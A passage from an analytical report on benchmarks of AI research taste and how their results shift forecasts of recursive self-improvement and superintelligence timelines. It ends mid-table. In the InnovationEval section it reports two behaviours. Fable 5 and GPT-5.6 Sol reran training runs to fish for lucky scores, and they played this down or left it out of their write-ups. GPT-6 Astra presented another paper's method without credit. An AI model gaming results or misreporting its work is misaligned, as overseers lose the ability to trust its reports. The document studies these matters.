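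Plotting taste against general capability instead of time shows the same break. The compute multiplier used to double with every 15.7-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but since GPT-5.2 it has doubled with every 4.6-point gain. Faster growth in general capability therefore can't explain the whole change. However, the new trend covers less than ten months of model releases, and resampling can't show whether it will last.

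### Why final scores show no break

Final performance has grown much more steadily. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months), with no statistically significant break in the trend.

The two measures can differ this much because more hours on the same task bring diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of the hours adds a sixth of the expert's final score, so the expert scores 0.5 after 5 hours, 0.67 after 10, 0.83 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.5 has a compute multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125, while a model that finishes level with the expert has a multiplier of 1. The second model's final performance is twice as good, but its compute multiplier is eight times as high.

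This made-up curve matches the published results surprisingly well. GPT-5.2's final performance of 0.70 would imply a compute multiplier of 0.29, and the measured value is 0.28. For Opus 4.6, with a final performance of 0.78, both values are 0.40. If the curve continues the same way past 40 hours, the implied multiplier is within a factor of two of the measured one for 19 of the 20 models.

It may also explain the break in December 2025. If final performance doubles every 14.6 months throughout, then on this curve the compute multiplier doubles about every 14 months when models are at a quarter of the experts' performance and every 3.5 months by the time they match the experts. These figures are close to the two rates Jaffe and Sherburn measured. Perhaps AI taste kept improving steadily, and models had just reached the range where a slightly better result takes an expert many more hours.

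The compute savings would still be real, but the three-month doubling time would then depend on how quickly returns diminish on these particular tasks. In research where results keep improving strongly with more compute, the same gain in final performance would save less compute. The data can't settle the matter, because the intervals on final performance are wide enough to hide a modest break.

### Letting the model do its own coding

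Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder could make models look worse than they are, because a Researcher who never sees the code may miss problems that would be obvious to whoever wrote it. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, with the same time limits and six runs per task.

Opus 4.8 had almost the same compute multiplier when it worked through the Coder (0.84) as when it did its own coding (0.80). The ratio is 1.05, but its interval runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so using the Coder could still help or hurt noticeably.

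The agent working alone did about three times as many training runs with the same chip time, scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the visible score. It also cost about half as much, with AI model fees of $101 per run instead of $190. The additional training runs did not produce better results, which fits the idea that choosing and interpreting experiments matters more than how many are run.

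This check covered only Opus 4.8, which is also the model behind the Coder. A newer model such as Opus 5.5 might gain more from doing its own coding, because in the standard set-up a weaker model codes for it.

### Hiding the scoring rule

TasteVal's Researchers can see a reliable score after every attempt, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress and may choose a bad one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knows that a hidden score exists but not how it works, and no longer has access to the visible test sample.

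Without the scoring rule, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier on these four tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are roughly half, but neither is statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had the scoring rule when they set the baseline. An expert would probably have done worse without it too, but nobody has measured by how much.

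Both models usually responded by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

The gap between the two models hardly changed without the scoring rule. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 8 times Opus 4.5's with the rule and about 9.5 times without it. This gives no sign that taste is improving more slowly on less clearly defined tasks, but two models and four tasks are too few to rule it out.

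### Judging noisy results

Models are still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run, which is a serious weakness when a researcher tries many ideas. Suppose a researcher tests ten changes once each, and none of them makes a difference. The best result will on average beat the true score by about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. A researcher who doesn't know how much scores vary between runs could easily mistake this for progress.

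The experts typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and rarely gave up on an idea halfway. In the best expert runs, the Researcher proposed about 49 experiments and cancelled 5.4 of them. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24 and cancelled 0.6, usually because of a bug. The experts also asked many more questions about work in progress, with a median of 28 per run. About a third of the model runs included no questions, and the median among the rest was four.

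Fable 5.1 probably did better than the experts overall on TasteVal despite these habits. That may be partly because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have low-noise scoring. Poor judgement about noise would probably do more harm in research with noisier results, or with experiments too expensive to repeat.

Newer models are better at using the whole budget. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

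### Reasons for doubt in both directions

Opus 5.5's lead could be smaller in real AI research. TasteVal's tasks need only one chip, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and nobody has to coordinate with other researchers. METR lists 16 features that make tasks messy like real work. By Jaffe and Sherburn's own rating, TasteVal's tasks have an average of 7.5 of these features, about twice as many as the tasks in METR's original time-horizon study. But they acknowledge that the missing features are among the most important for frontier research.

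The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per run from the best experts, compared with 0.5 from Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions weren't detailed enough. Across all the human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten chip hours than in the first ten. Rejected proposals don't use any of the compute budget, so the rejections probably didn't affect the multiplier much, but they must have taken time and patience to deal with.

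Other features of the test favour the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best set-up for each model, and an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. For the price of one expert, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result, but that would take 32 times as many chip hours, and taste matters because it saves chip hours. Spending the money on more thinking between experiments makes more sense, and Opus 5.0 did score higher when it had to think for longer.

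The rate of improvement is similarly uncertain. The strongest solutions were skilful tunings and adaptations of known methods, with no new ideas. If models have already made most of the gains available that way, further progress may be slower. But AI companies may not yet train their models specifically for experimental taste, and progress could speed up if they start.

The serial budget may also lead us to underestimate the growth. If returns to extra chips diminish according to the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65, the number of chips that better taste can replace has recently doubled about every two months rather than every three.

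TasteVal's largest omission is the skill of choosing research problems, which may be improving more slowly than everything it measures. Other tests give some reason to think that models are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

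## Can AI systems choose good problems and have new ideas?

Every Researcher in TasteVal works on a problem that somebody else picked, and can do well without new ideas. The evidence on problem choice and invention is thinner than the evidence on experimental taste, and less favourable to AI. In tests from 2026, models mostly did well by combining known methods, and fell far short when they had to invent something as good as a recent human method.

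AI companies don't yet seem to rely on AI for these decisions either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Technical primer* (2026) that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Known methods and new ones

Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much was new in 540 of the solutions that models submitted on TasteVal. They took 30 from each of 18 models, split equally among each model's best, middling and worst runs. Fable 5.0 sorted the solutions into four classes, searching the web for earlier versions of each idea. The experts' submissions went through the same process.

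| Class | What the submission does | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components, using each essentially as published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published component | 8% |
| Invented | Includes at least one structural component that is not in the literature | 0% |

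None of the 540 model submissions was classified as Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked at about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the top tenth of runs and found no inventions. So the models don't seem to have had new ideas and then dropped them.

The experts didn't invent anything either, so the models were not behind them on this measure. But there were only 24 experts, and if experts invented something in one attempt out of ten, 24 attempts would still include no inventions about 8% of the time. There is also little reason to invent in TasteVal, because with 40 hours on one chip and a reliable score after every attempt, adapting something that already works is usually safer. Modified and Invented are also hard to tell apart, because a thorough search will find some precedent for almost any component.

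Submissions became somewhat more original. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions was Modified. Most runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 ended in a Tuned submission, while most of the better runs ended in a Composed one. This may be because adapting methods helps, or just because stronger models do more of it.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives models more time and directly tests whether they can develop something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times TasteVal's budget, to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The technique had to beat a strong existing one.

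Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing technique. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Even that seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing technique.

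Both models also reran almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. By contrast, the best experts on TasteVal measured random variation so that it wouldn't mislead them. If a company has to check whether each claimed discovery is due to chance, its human researchers could become the bottleneck again.

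GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the study. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the study could not test whether they would have thought of the method themselves. Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it presented without naming the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 had the text of the paper and still didn't match the published result.

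A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model that can't get a method to work when given the paper could also implement a good idea of its own badly and conclude that the idea was wrong. TasteVal separates taste from implementation to avoid this problem, but InnovationEval combines them.

The 15% doesn't measure AI inventiveness as a fraction of human inventiveness either, because SDPO is a single paper that Epoch AI chose after it had succeeded. Most human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably fail to match it too.

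### Unpublished research questions

Memorisation is less of a problem if the answer isn't public yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' authors then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

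The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Because the code worked, the rejections point to research judgement as the weakness more clearly than Epoch AI's study does.

Such tests are rare. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that progress towards automated research has mainly been evaluated with benchmarks, which cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. A shadow evaluation can cover messier questions, but it needs authors willing to share unpublished work and spend time grading. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one answer may grade a different one too harshly.

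Humans had also chosen the question in both studies. Hall and Myers' study in political economy is still the closest thing to a direct test of problem choice, and in it models were weaker at picking questions than at designing studies.

### Predicting citations

Carrying out an idea is slow and expensive, so several research groups test whether models can recognise a good one. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by its expected citations in all future years:

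I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where c₁(p) is the number of new citations that paper p gets in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on.

One dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. A model reads both titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations. On 1,000 test pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 81.6% of the time. Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% after reinforcement learning on the citation data. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended, so it had learned more than which older papers were famous.

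Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas. For each starting paper, the second model writes several proposals, the judge compares every pair, and each proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The trained model's proposals rated higher for potential impact than the original model's. But this process rewards ideas that resemble the abstracts of highly cited papers, and the model gets its reward without anyone having to carry out the idea.

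Predicting citations is much easier than choosing research that works. An abstract is written after the research is finished, and it usually reports that the method succeeded. Many failed projects never become papers, so the pairs leave out most of the bad choices that a researcher needs to avoid.

Citations also depend on what other researchers find interesting. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on synthetic training data, partly because it predicts that data methods will go out of date sooner. That is a sensible guess about future attention, but it doesn't require knowing whether either method works. An AI company might care more about a dull change that saves 5% of its training compute, even if few outsiders would ever cite it.

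Models can also do well on one version of this test and badly on another. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that frontier models were close to chance at judging research quality. They were too generous and put too many papers in the middle categories. The proposed remedy is to train models on what each field published and how prestigious the journals were. That might produce a better reviewer, but journals can share a field's blind spots.

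TastyBench, which Mahajan and colleagues published in December 2025, also has models rank completed papers. *Proof of Time* (2026) covers a wider range of forecasts: citations, peer-review awards, academics' future research directions, and improvements in the best benchmark scores. Those improvements depend on whether methods work, but a model could predict that a score will reach 90% next year without knowing how to achieve it.

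### Comparing ideas with later research

Another kind of test gives a model only the literature up to a certain date and checks whether its ideas resemble what researchers did afterwards. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) applied this test to 10 topics in AI and machine learning. It matched each idea against papers from the following 30 months and scored the idea higher if the matching papers had more citations or got into good venues.

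Only one of Jiang's two systems could look up relevant literature before proposing ideas. A language model judge's ratings of their ideas did not differ significantly, but the system with access to literature scored 2.5 times as high on the measure based on later papers. Ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on that measure, with a correlation of −0.29.

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound new but never become real research. That may be right, but the scoring method would produce some negative correlation even if it were wrong. A brilliant idea scores as badly as a useless one if nobody else has it within 30 months, because there is no paper to match it.

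*IdeaTaste* (2026) has some evidence on those unmatched ideas. It compares more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. As a group, the models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers and cited as wide a range of work, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

Experts then reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. AI proposals with no human counterpart did worst, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their ideas had already led to papers. The experts also had to predict whether the AI's ideas would succeed, since nobody had tried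 them.

If this pattern holds in AI research, models may be better at choosing a broad problem than at finding a promising way to attack it. Hall and Myers found almost the opposite. The two studies cover different fields, and matching what a community works on is a much lower standard than beating a leading scholar's choice of question.

### Agreeing with experts

Anthropic's TASTE avoids the problem of finished papers because it uses proposals for AI safety research that hasn't been done yet. But it scores models by how often they agree with experienced researchers, so it can't show whether the researchers were right. Fable 5's agreement rate exceeded chance by a little over a third as much as the estimated human rate did.

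Preference tests score a model by how often it agrees with experts, so a model with better judgement than the experts would not necessarily score higher. Suppose experts pick the more successful of two proposals 80% of the time. A model that always picked the more successful one would score only 80%, while a model that copied the experts' choices, including their mistakes, would score 100%. Preference tests are therefore useful while models are clearly worse than experts, but become misleading around the point where taste matters most for takeoff.

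In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated the same idea more than once, and their ratings shifted. The importance they gave to criteria such as clarity and applicability stayed stable, so they were applying the same standards differently on different occasions. Some disagreement between a model and an expert is therefore noise in the expert's ratings.

None of these tests compares the results of carrying out both the chosen and the rejected ideas. That would be the most direct test of problem choice, but it would require funding many projects that experts expect to fail.

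### Shallow and deep improvements

Invention may matter more in the long run than in a 40-hour test. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but can only reach the lower branches. Humans are slower but can reach every apple. The share of apples still on the tree is

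p × e^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − p) × e^(−rₕxₕ)

where p is the share within the agent's reach, xₕ and xₐ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and rₕ and rₐ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and, for the same money, finds them five times as fast as a human (rₕ = 0.1 and rₐ = 0.5).

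| Amount spent | Apples left, humans only | Apples left, agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 62% |
| 5 | 61% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 40% |

The agent is far ahead at first, but humans overtake it after about 9 units of spending. With a budget of 10, the best plan is to spend 3.6 on agents and the rest on humans, which leaves only 26% of the apples.

Running more agents doesn't help once the easy improvements have been found. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026, agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in one week to one month. But running the agent twice would not double the improvement.

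Their examples include a public competition to train a small, GPT-2-sized language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One deep improvement was Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights during training. It cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. AI agents contributed improvements such as replacing slow Python loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2%.

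Contestants got speed-ups of about 30% by importing existing techniques from elsewhere. This was more than Muon achieved, even though Muon was a deeper improvement. An AI that is good at finding and combining known methods could therefore be very valuable until it runs out of methods to import.

#### One number for taste

This is a problem for any model that describes taste with a single number. In the example above, two trees could each have half their apples left. The first, which agents have worked on, has 10% of its original apples left on the low branches and 40% on the high ones. The second, which humans have worked on, has 30% left on the low branches and 20% on the high ones.

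If another 3 units are spent on each tree, a human picks 13% of the original apples from either one, whereas the agent picks 8% from the first and 23% from the second. The same agent is therefore 0.6 times as productive as a human on the first tree and 1.8 times as productive on the second.

The AI Futures Model can't represent this difference. It would give both trees the same software efficiency, and the agent's taste would multiply research effort equally in both cases. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model, unlike most others, has a taste variable, but they doubt that it could reproduce this behaviour because it still uses one number to describe the state of the software.

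The difference also affects which researchers a project should keep. In the AI Futures Model, AI replaces every human whose taste it exceeds. If a company measured its agent on the second tree and then replaced all its researchers, it could no longer reach the high apples, and progress would stop until a more capable agent arrived.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. On TasteVal, the models show no sign of running out of improvements before the experts do. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results for shorter budgets, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every budget from 10 to 40 hours. In the apple-picking model, its lead would eventually shrink, but 40 hours may be too short to use up the easy improvements, especially on tasks that nobody has worked on before.

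*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. This is some evidence against a hard limit, but Cunningham and Shetty also expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies often release new models that can each do a little more than the last, and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

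Whether agents could keep improving themselves without humans depends on how many improvements are just beyond those they can currently find. Each generation's improvements make the next generation better at finding harder ones. If the newly findable improvements increase this ability by more than the last gain did, progress continues to accelerate. If there are few of them, progress slows down, however quickly the agents work.

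The apple-picking model can't predict which of these will happen, because it defines a low apple as one that an agent can reach. It also leaves out experiment compute and the ability to search in promising places, which is a large part of taste. Researchers could still test its central claim by starting human experts and AI models from a solution that other agents had already improved as far as they could. If the models' multipliers were much lower than on a fresh task, forecasters would need at least two numbers for taste, one for how efficiently an AI finds improvements and one for how deep an improvement it can find.

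## How do measurements of taste change takeoff forecasts?

TasteVal's results suggest that AI taste now improves faster than any of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had assumed. In August 2026, two of them based their parameters partly on early results. When Jaffe and Sherburn later put their measured rate into the AI Futures Model, its estimated chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. Their calculation relies on the untested assumption that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on eight small tasks.

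### The revisions of August 2026

Lifland raised his median taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations per year of progress at the present pace, and his ratio between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* attributes both changes to early results from TasteVal. Halstead, also influenced by TasteVal, published his parameters for the first time, choosing a slope of 2.69 and a ratio of 4.35. Kokotajlo kept his slope at 3 and his ratio at 4 because his slope was already higher than Lifland's and Halstead's.

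Halstead also thought the results were evidence about coding. Opus 5.0 seemed to be as good as the experts, and if human-level taste was closer than the forecasters had believed, human-level coding probably was too. The model does not include this inference, so he considered it separately.

The benchmark and the forecasts are not fully independent, because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead all supported the design of TasteVal.

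### Taste per point of general capability

The forecasters' slopes and TasteVal's results are in different units. To compare them, one can work out how many points the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has to rise for taste to double. Kokotajlo's ratio of 4 means that taste doubles twice over the 3.09 standard deviations between the median and the 99.9th percentile. At 3 standard deviations a year, that makes

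3 × 2/3.09 = 1.94 doublings a year

The August model has the ECI rising by 15 points a year, so taste doubles every 15/1.94 = 7.7 points, or about 8.

Jaffe and Sherburn's measured rates are already in these units. They found one doubling per 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and one per 4.6 points since (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). Their method replaces two guesses with one measurement because it does not require an estimate of how much human researchers differ.

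The last column of the table gives b, which is how long each doubling of research speed takes relative to the one before, when only taste improves. The calculation uses the December 2025 median for how quickly research gets harder, and assumes that a year of progress at the present pace is worth 15 points throughout. The slopes in the TasteVal rows are the ones that would produce the measured rates if the ratio were 4.

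| Estimate | Taste slope | Best-to-median ratio | ECI points per doubling of taste | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, before GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 10.1 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8.1 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 7.7 | 0.89 |
| TasteVal, since GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.71 |

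On these assumptions, b falls below 1 when taste doubles at least once every 9.2 points. Lifland's revision moved his estimate close to that threshold but not past it. TasteVal's recent rate is well past it and gives almost exactly the b of 0.7 that the AI 2027 forecast implied. If this measurement is right, it would reverse most of the slowdown that came with the December model's lower estimate of the taste slope.

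Even the slow end of TasteVal's interval, 8.8 points, is just enough for a taste-only singularity with these parameters. The interval includes Kokotajlo's and Halstead's rates but not Lifland's. Individual models are scattered widely around the trend. Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so the trend predicts a 16% higher compute multiplier, but its multiplier is 68% higher (0.84 against 0.50). GPT-5.4 has a lower multiplier than the older GPT-5.2.

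### Putting the measured rate into the model

Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's parameters from 16 August, then replaced his rate of taste improvement with theirs.

| Result | Kokotajlo's rate (about 8 points per doubling) | TasteVal's rate (4.6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
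| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Kokotajlo's parameters are a good choice for this substitution because he hadn't adjusted them to fit the early results. He also expected the fastest progress of the three, so the same substitution with Lifland's parameters would probably give later dates but a larger change in the chance of a taste-only singularity.

The median date moves by only about a year and a half, partly because taste has little effect until AI is better than most of the researchers it would replace. Faster improvement in taste shortens the period after that point much more than the period before it. With a ratio of 4, going from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile takes 12 months of progress at the present pace if taste improves at Kokotajlo's rate, and 7 months if it improves at TasteVal's.

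Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume, among other things, that the recent trend continues, which so far covers about three doublings. A superintelligent AI researcher, at 9.3 standard deviations above the median, would have a taste of about 65 on Kokotajlo's scale before any upper limit is applied, six doublings above the median human. The simulations therefore extend the trend far beyond the measured range.

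### From one chip to frontier research

The substitution is valid only if the rate of improvement carries over to frontier research. The level of taste doesn't need to carry over, and it almost certainly doesn't. If TasteVal's experts were typical of researchers at a leading AI company, the best of three would have a taste of about 1.5 on Kokotajlo's scale, and Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times that, would have about 3.4, close to the 4 that the model requires for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Yet people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

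A constant gap between AI's taste on TasteVal and its taste in frontier research would not matter much. If its taste in frontier research were always a third of the TasteVal estimate, AI would reach any given level of taste 7.3 ECI points later, or about six months later at 15 points a year. Taste would still improve at the same rate, and the chance of a taste-only singularity would not change.

But the gap may not be constant. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a different set of tasks, compute budget, Coder or group of experts could change the doubling time as well as the individual scores. When they recalculated the results for budgets below 40 hours, the recent doubling time lengthened as the budget shrank, though it stayed within the original interval for budgets of 10 hours or more. Growth might be even faster on long projects, or the pattern might just reflect how returns diminish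 on these particular tasks, as discussed earlier.

The experiment with hidden scoring rules is more encouraging for the assumption, since the gap between an older and a newer model remained even without a clear score. But those tasks also ran on one chip.

The substitution also treats a doubling of the compute multiplier as a doubling of taste in the AI Futures Model, whereas in the earlier example doubling the multiplier raised research effort by 34% to 100%. Kokotajlo's rate is about 0.6 times TasteVal's (4.6/7.7). So if doubling the multiplier raises research effort by only about 50% (a factor of 2^0.6), which is within that range, TasteVal implies no faster progress than he had already assumed. Jaffe and Sherburn could narrow the range by reporting how much of each model's saving comes from running fewer experiments, which is worth more, and how much from running smaller ones.

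### The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the rest of research taste, such as choosing problems, improves as fast per ECI point as the part they measure. If the rest improves more slowly, they regard their forecasts as upper bounds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a project's experiments depends equally on experimental taste and problem choice, so that overall taste is the geometric mean of the two. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points and problem choice every 15.7, as experimental taste did before GPT-5.2, the average number of doublings per point is

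½ × (1/4.6) + ½ × (1/15.7) = 0.14

Overall taste then doubles every 7.1 points, close to Kokotajlo's original rate. If problem choice didn't improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, right at the threshold for a taste-only singularity with the December medians.

This seems a more serious problem than the small number of tasks. More tasks would narrow the interval around 4.6, but they would not show how fast problem choice is improving. Existing tests of problem choice don't measure it in units that fit the model. The substitution is better evidence that a fast takeoff is plausible than that its probability is near 88%.

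### From points to dates

How much taste improves with each ECI point affects both the chance of a taste-only singularity and the forecast dates, while the time it takes to gain a point affects only the dates. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on the company's internal index since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. This was a 1.9-fold increase, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If points on that index are comparable to ECI points, a gain of 4.6 points would take less than two months instead of almost four.

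This evidence changed the forecasts more than TasteVal did. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's August parameters, the chance of this had been less than 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for SAR was February 2027. In the median simulation, AI taste had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026.

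They also tried a simpler calculation that extends the recent improvement in taste in a straight line. It gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### A model that leaves taste out

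Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Unlike the AI Futures Model, theirs has no simulation of the future, only a condition that observers could check against data as it arrives:

(return to research) × g × (capability gained from software efficiency) > 1

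Here g is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The return to research is how fast software efficiency grows relative to the research that goes into it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have recently tripled each year, so the return is 1. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of ECI points that a model gains when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that software efficiency has the same effect. The condition is then

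g > 1/6.5 = 0.154

With a return of 1, software progress keeps its pace only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, but it also doubles the research needed for each further percentage gain. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort to keep progress steady, and more than double it for progress to accelerate.

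Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Opus 4.8, which is one point above Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

They estimated the actual g from Anthropic's engineers, who reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI in 2026. Studies from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, had found no clear gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so

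g = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, the gain would have had to be almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and research as a whole speeds up less than engineering does. On the other hand, g is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so its current value is probably higher.

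The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies in which software efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold only 0.073, so the estimate of 0.087 would exceed it. But research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute that runs AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% is therefore weak evidence that progress wasn't yet self-sustaining.

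This model has no term for research taste. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason human labour could hold research back, and leave modelling it to future work.

### Adding taste to the condition

In their model, a more capable AI helps research only because each unit of compute that runs AI workers gets more done. They write the gain per ECI point as

g = γ × (share of research spending that runs AI workers)

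where γ says how much one point is worth compared with running more copies of the AI. Their range for γ is 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, AI workers would have to account for more than half of research spending to reach 0.154, and at 0.15 even all of it would not be enough.

Jaffe and Sherburn add a second way for capability to help, because better taste makes each unit of experiment compute more productive. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, the gain per point is

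ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151

They weight this by the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI:

g = γ × (AI workers' share) + 0.151 × (experiments' share)

Taste contributes 0.151, just below the threshold of 0.154, so a fully automated company needs only a small contribution from AI workers for progress to be self-sustaining. If spending is split evenly between AI workers and experiments, γ only has to exceed 0.157. If AI workers receive just 5%, it has to exceed about 0.21. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore conclude that progress would be self-sustaining for almost any division of spending once γ is above 0.21.

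The near match between 0.151 and 0.154 is a coincidence, which makes the result fragile. At the slow end of TasteVal's interval, taste contributes only 0.079 per point. A fully automated company that spent three quarters of its budget on experiments would then need a γ of about 0.38, which is outside the range. At the fast end, taste contributes 0.22 per point and could meet the condition without help from AI workers if experiments took at least 69% of spending.

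Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, so spending more on AI workers' thinking also improves their experiments. If γ already reflects some of that benefit, the sum counts it twice. The sum could also err in the other direction, because TasteVal measures savings in serial compute, which are worth more than the same proportional increase in the number of chips.

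### While humans still do part of the research

This result depends heavily on full automation. Money spent on human researchers counts towards neither term, since a more capable AI doesn't make the humans any better. The table uses 0.225 for γ, the middle of its range.

| Humans' share of spending | Experiments' share | AI workers' share | g without taste | g with taste |
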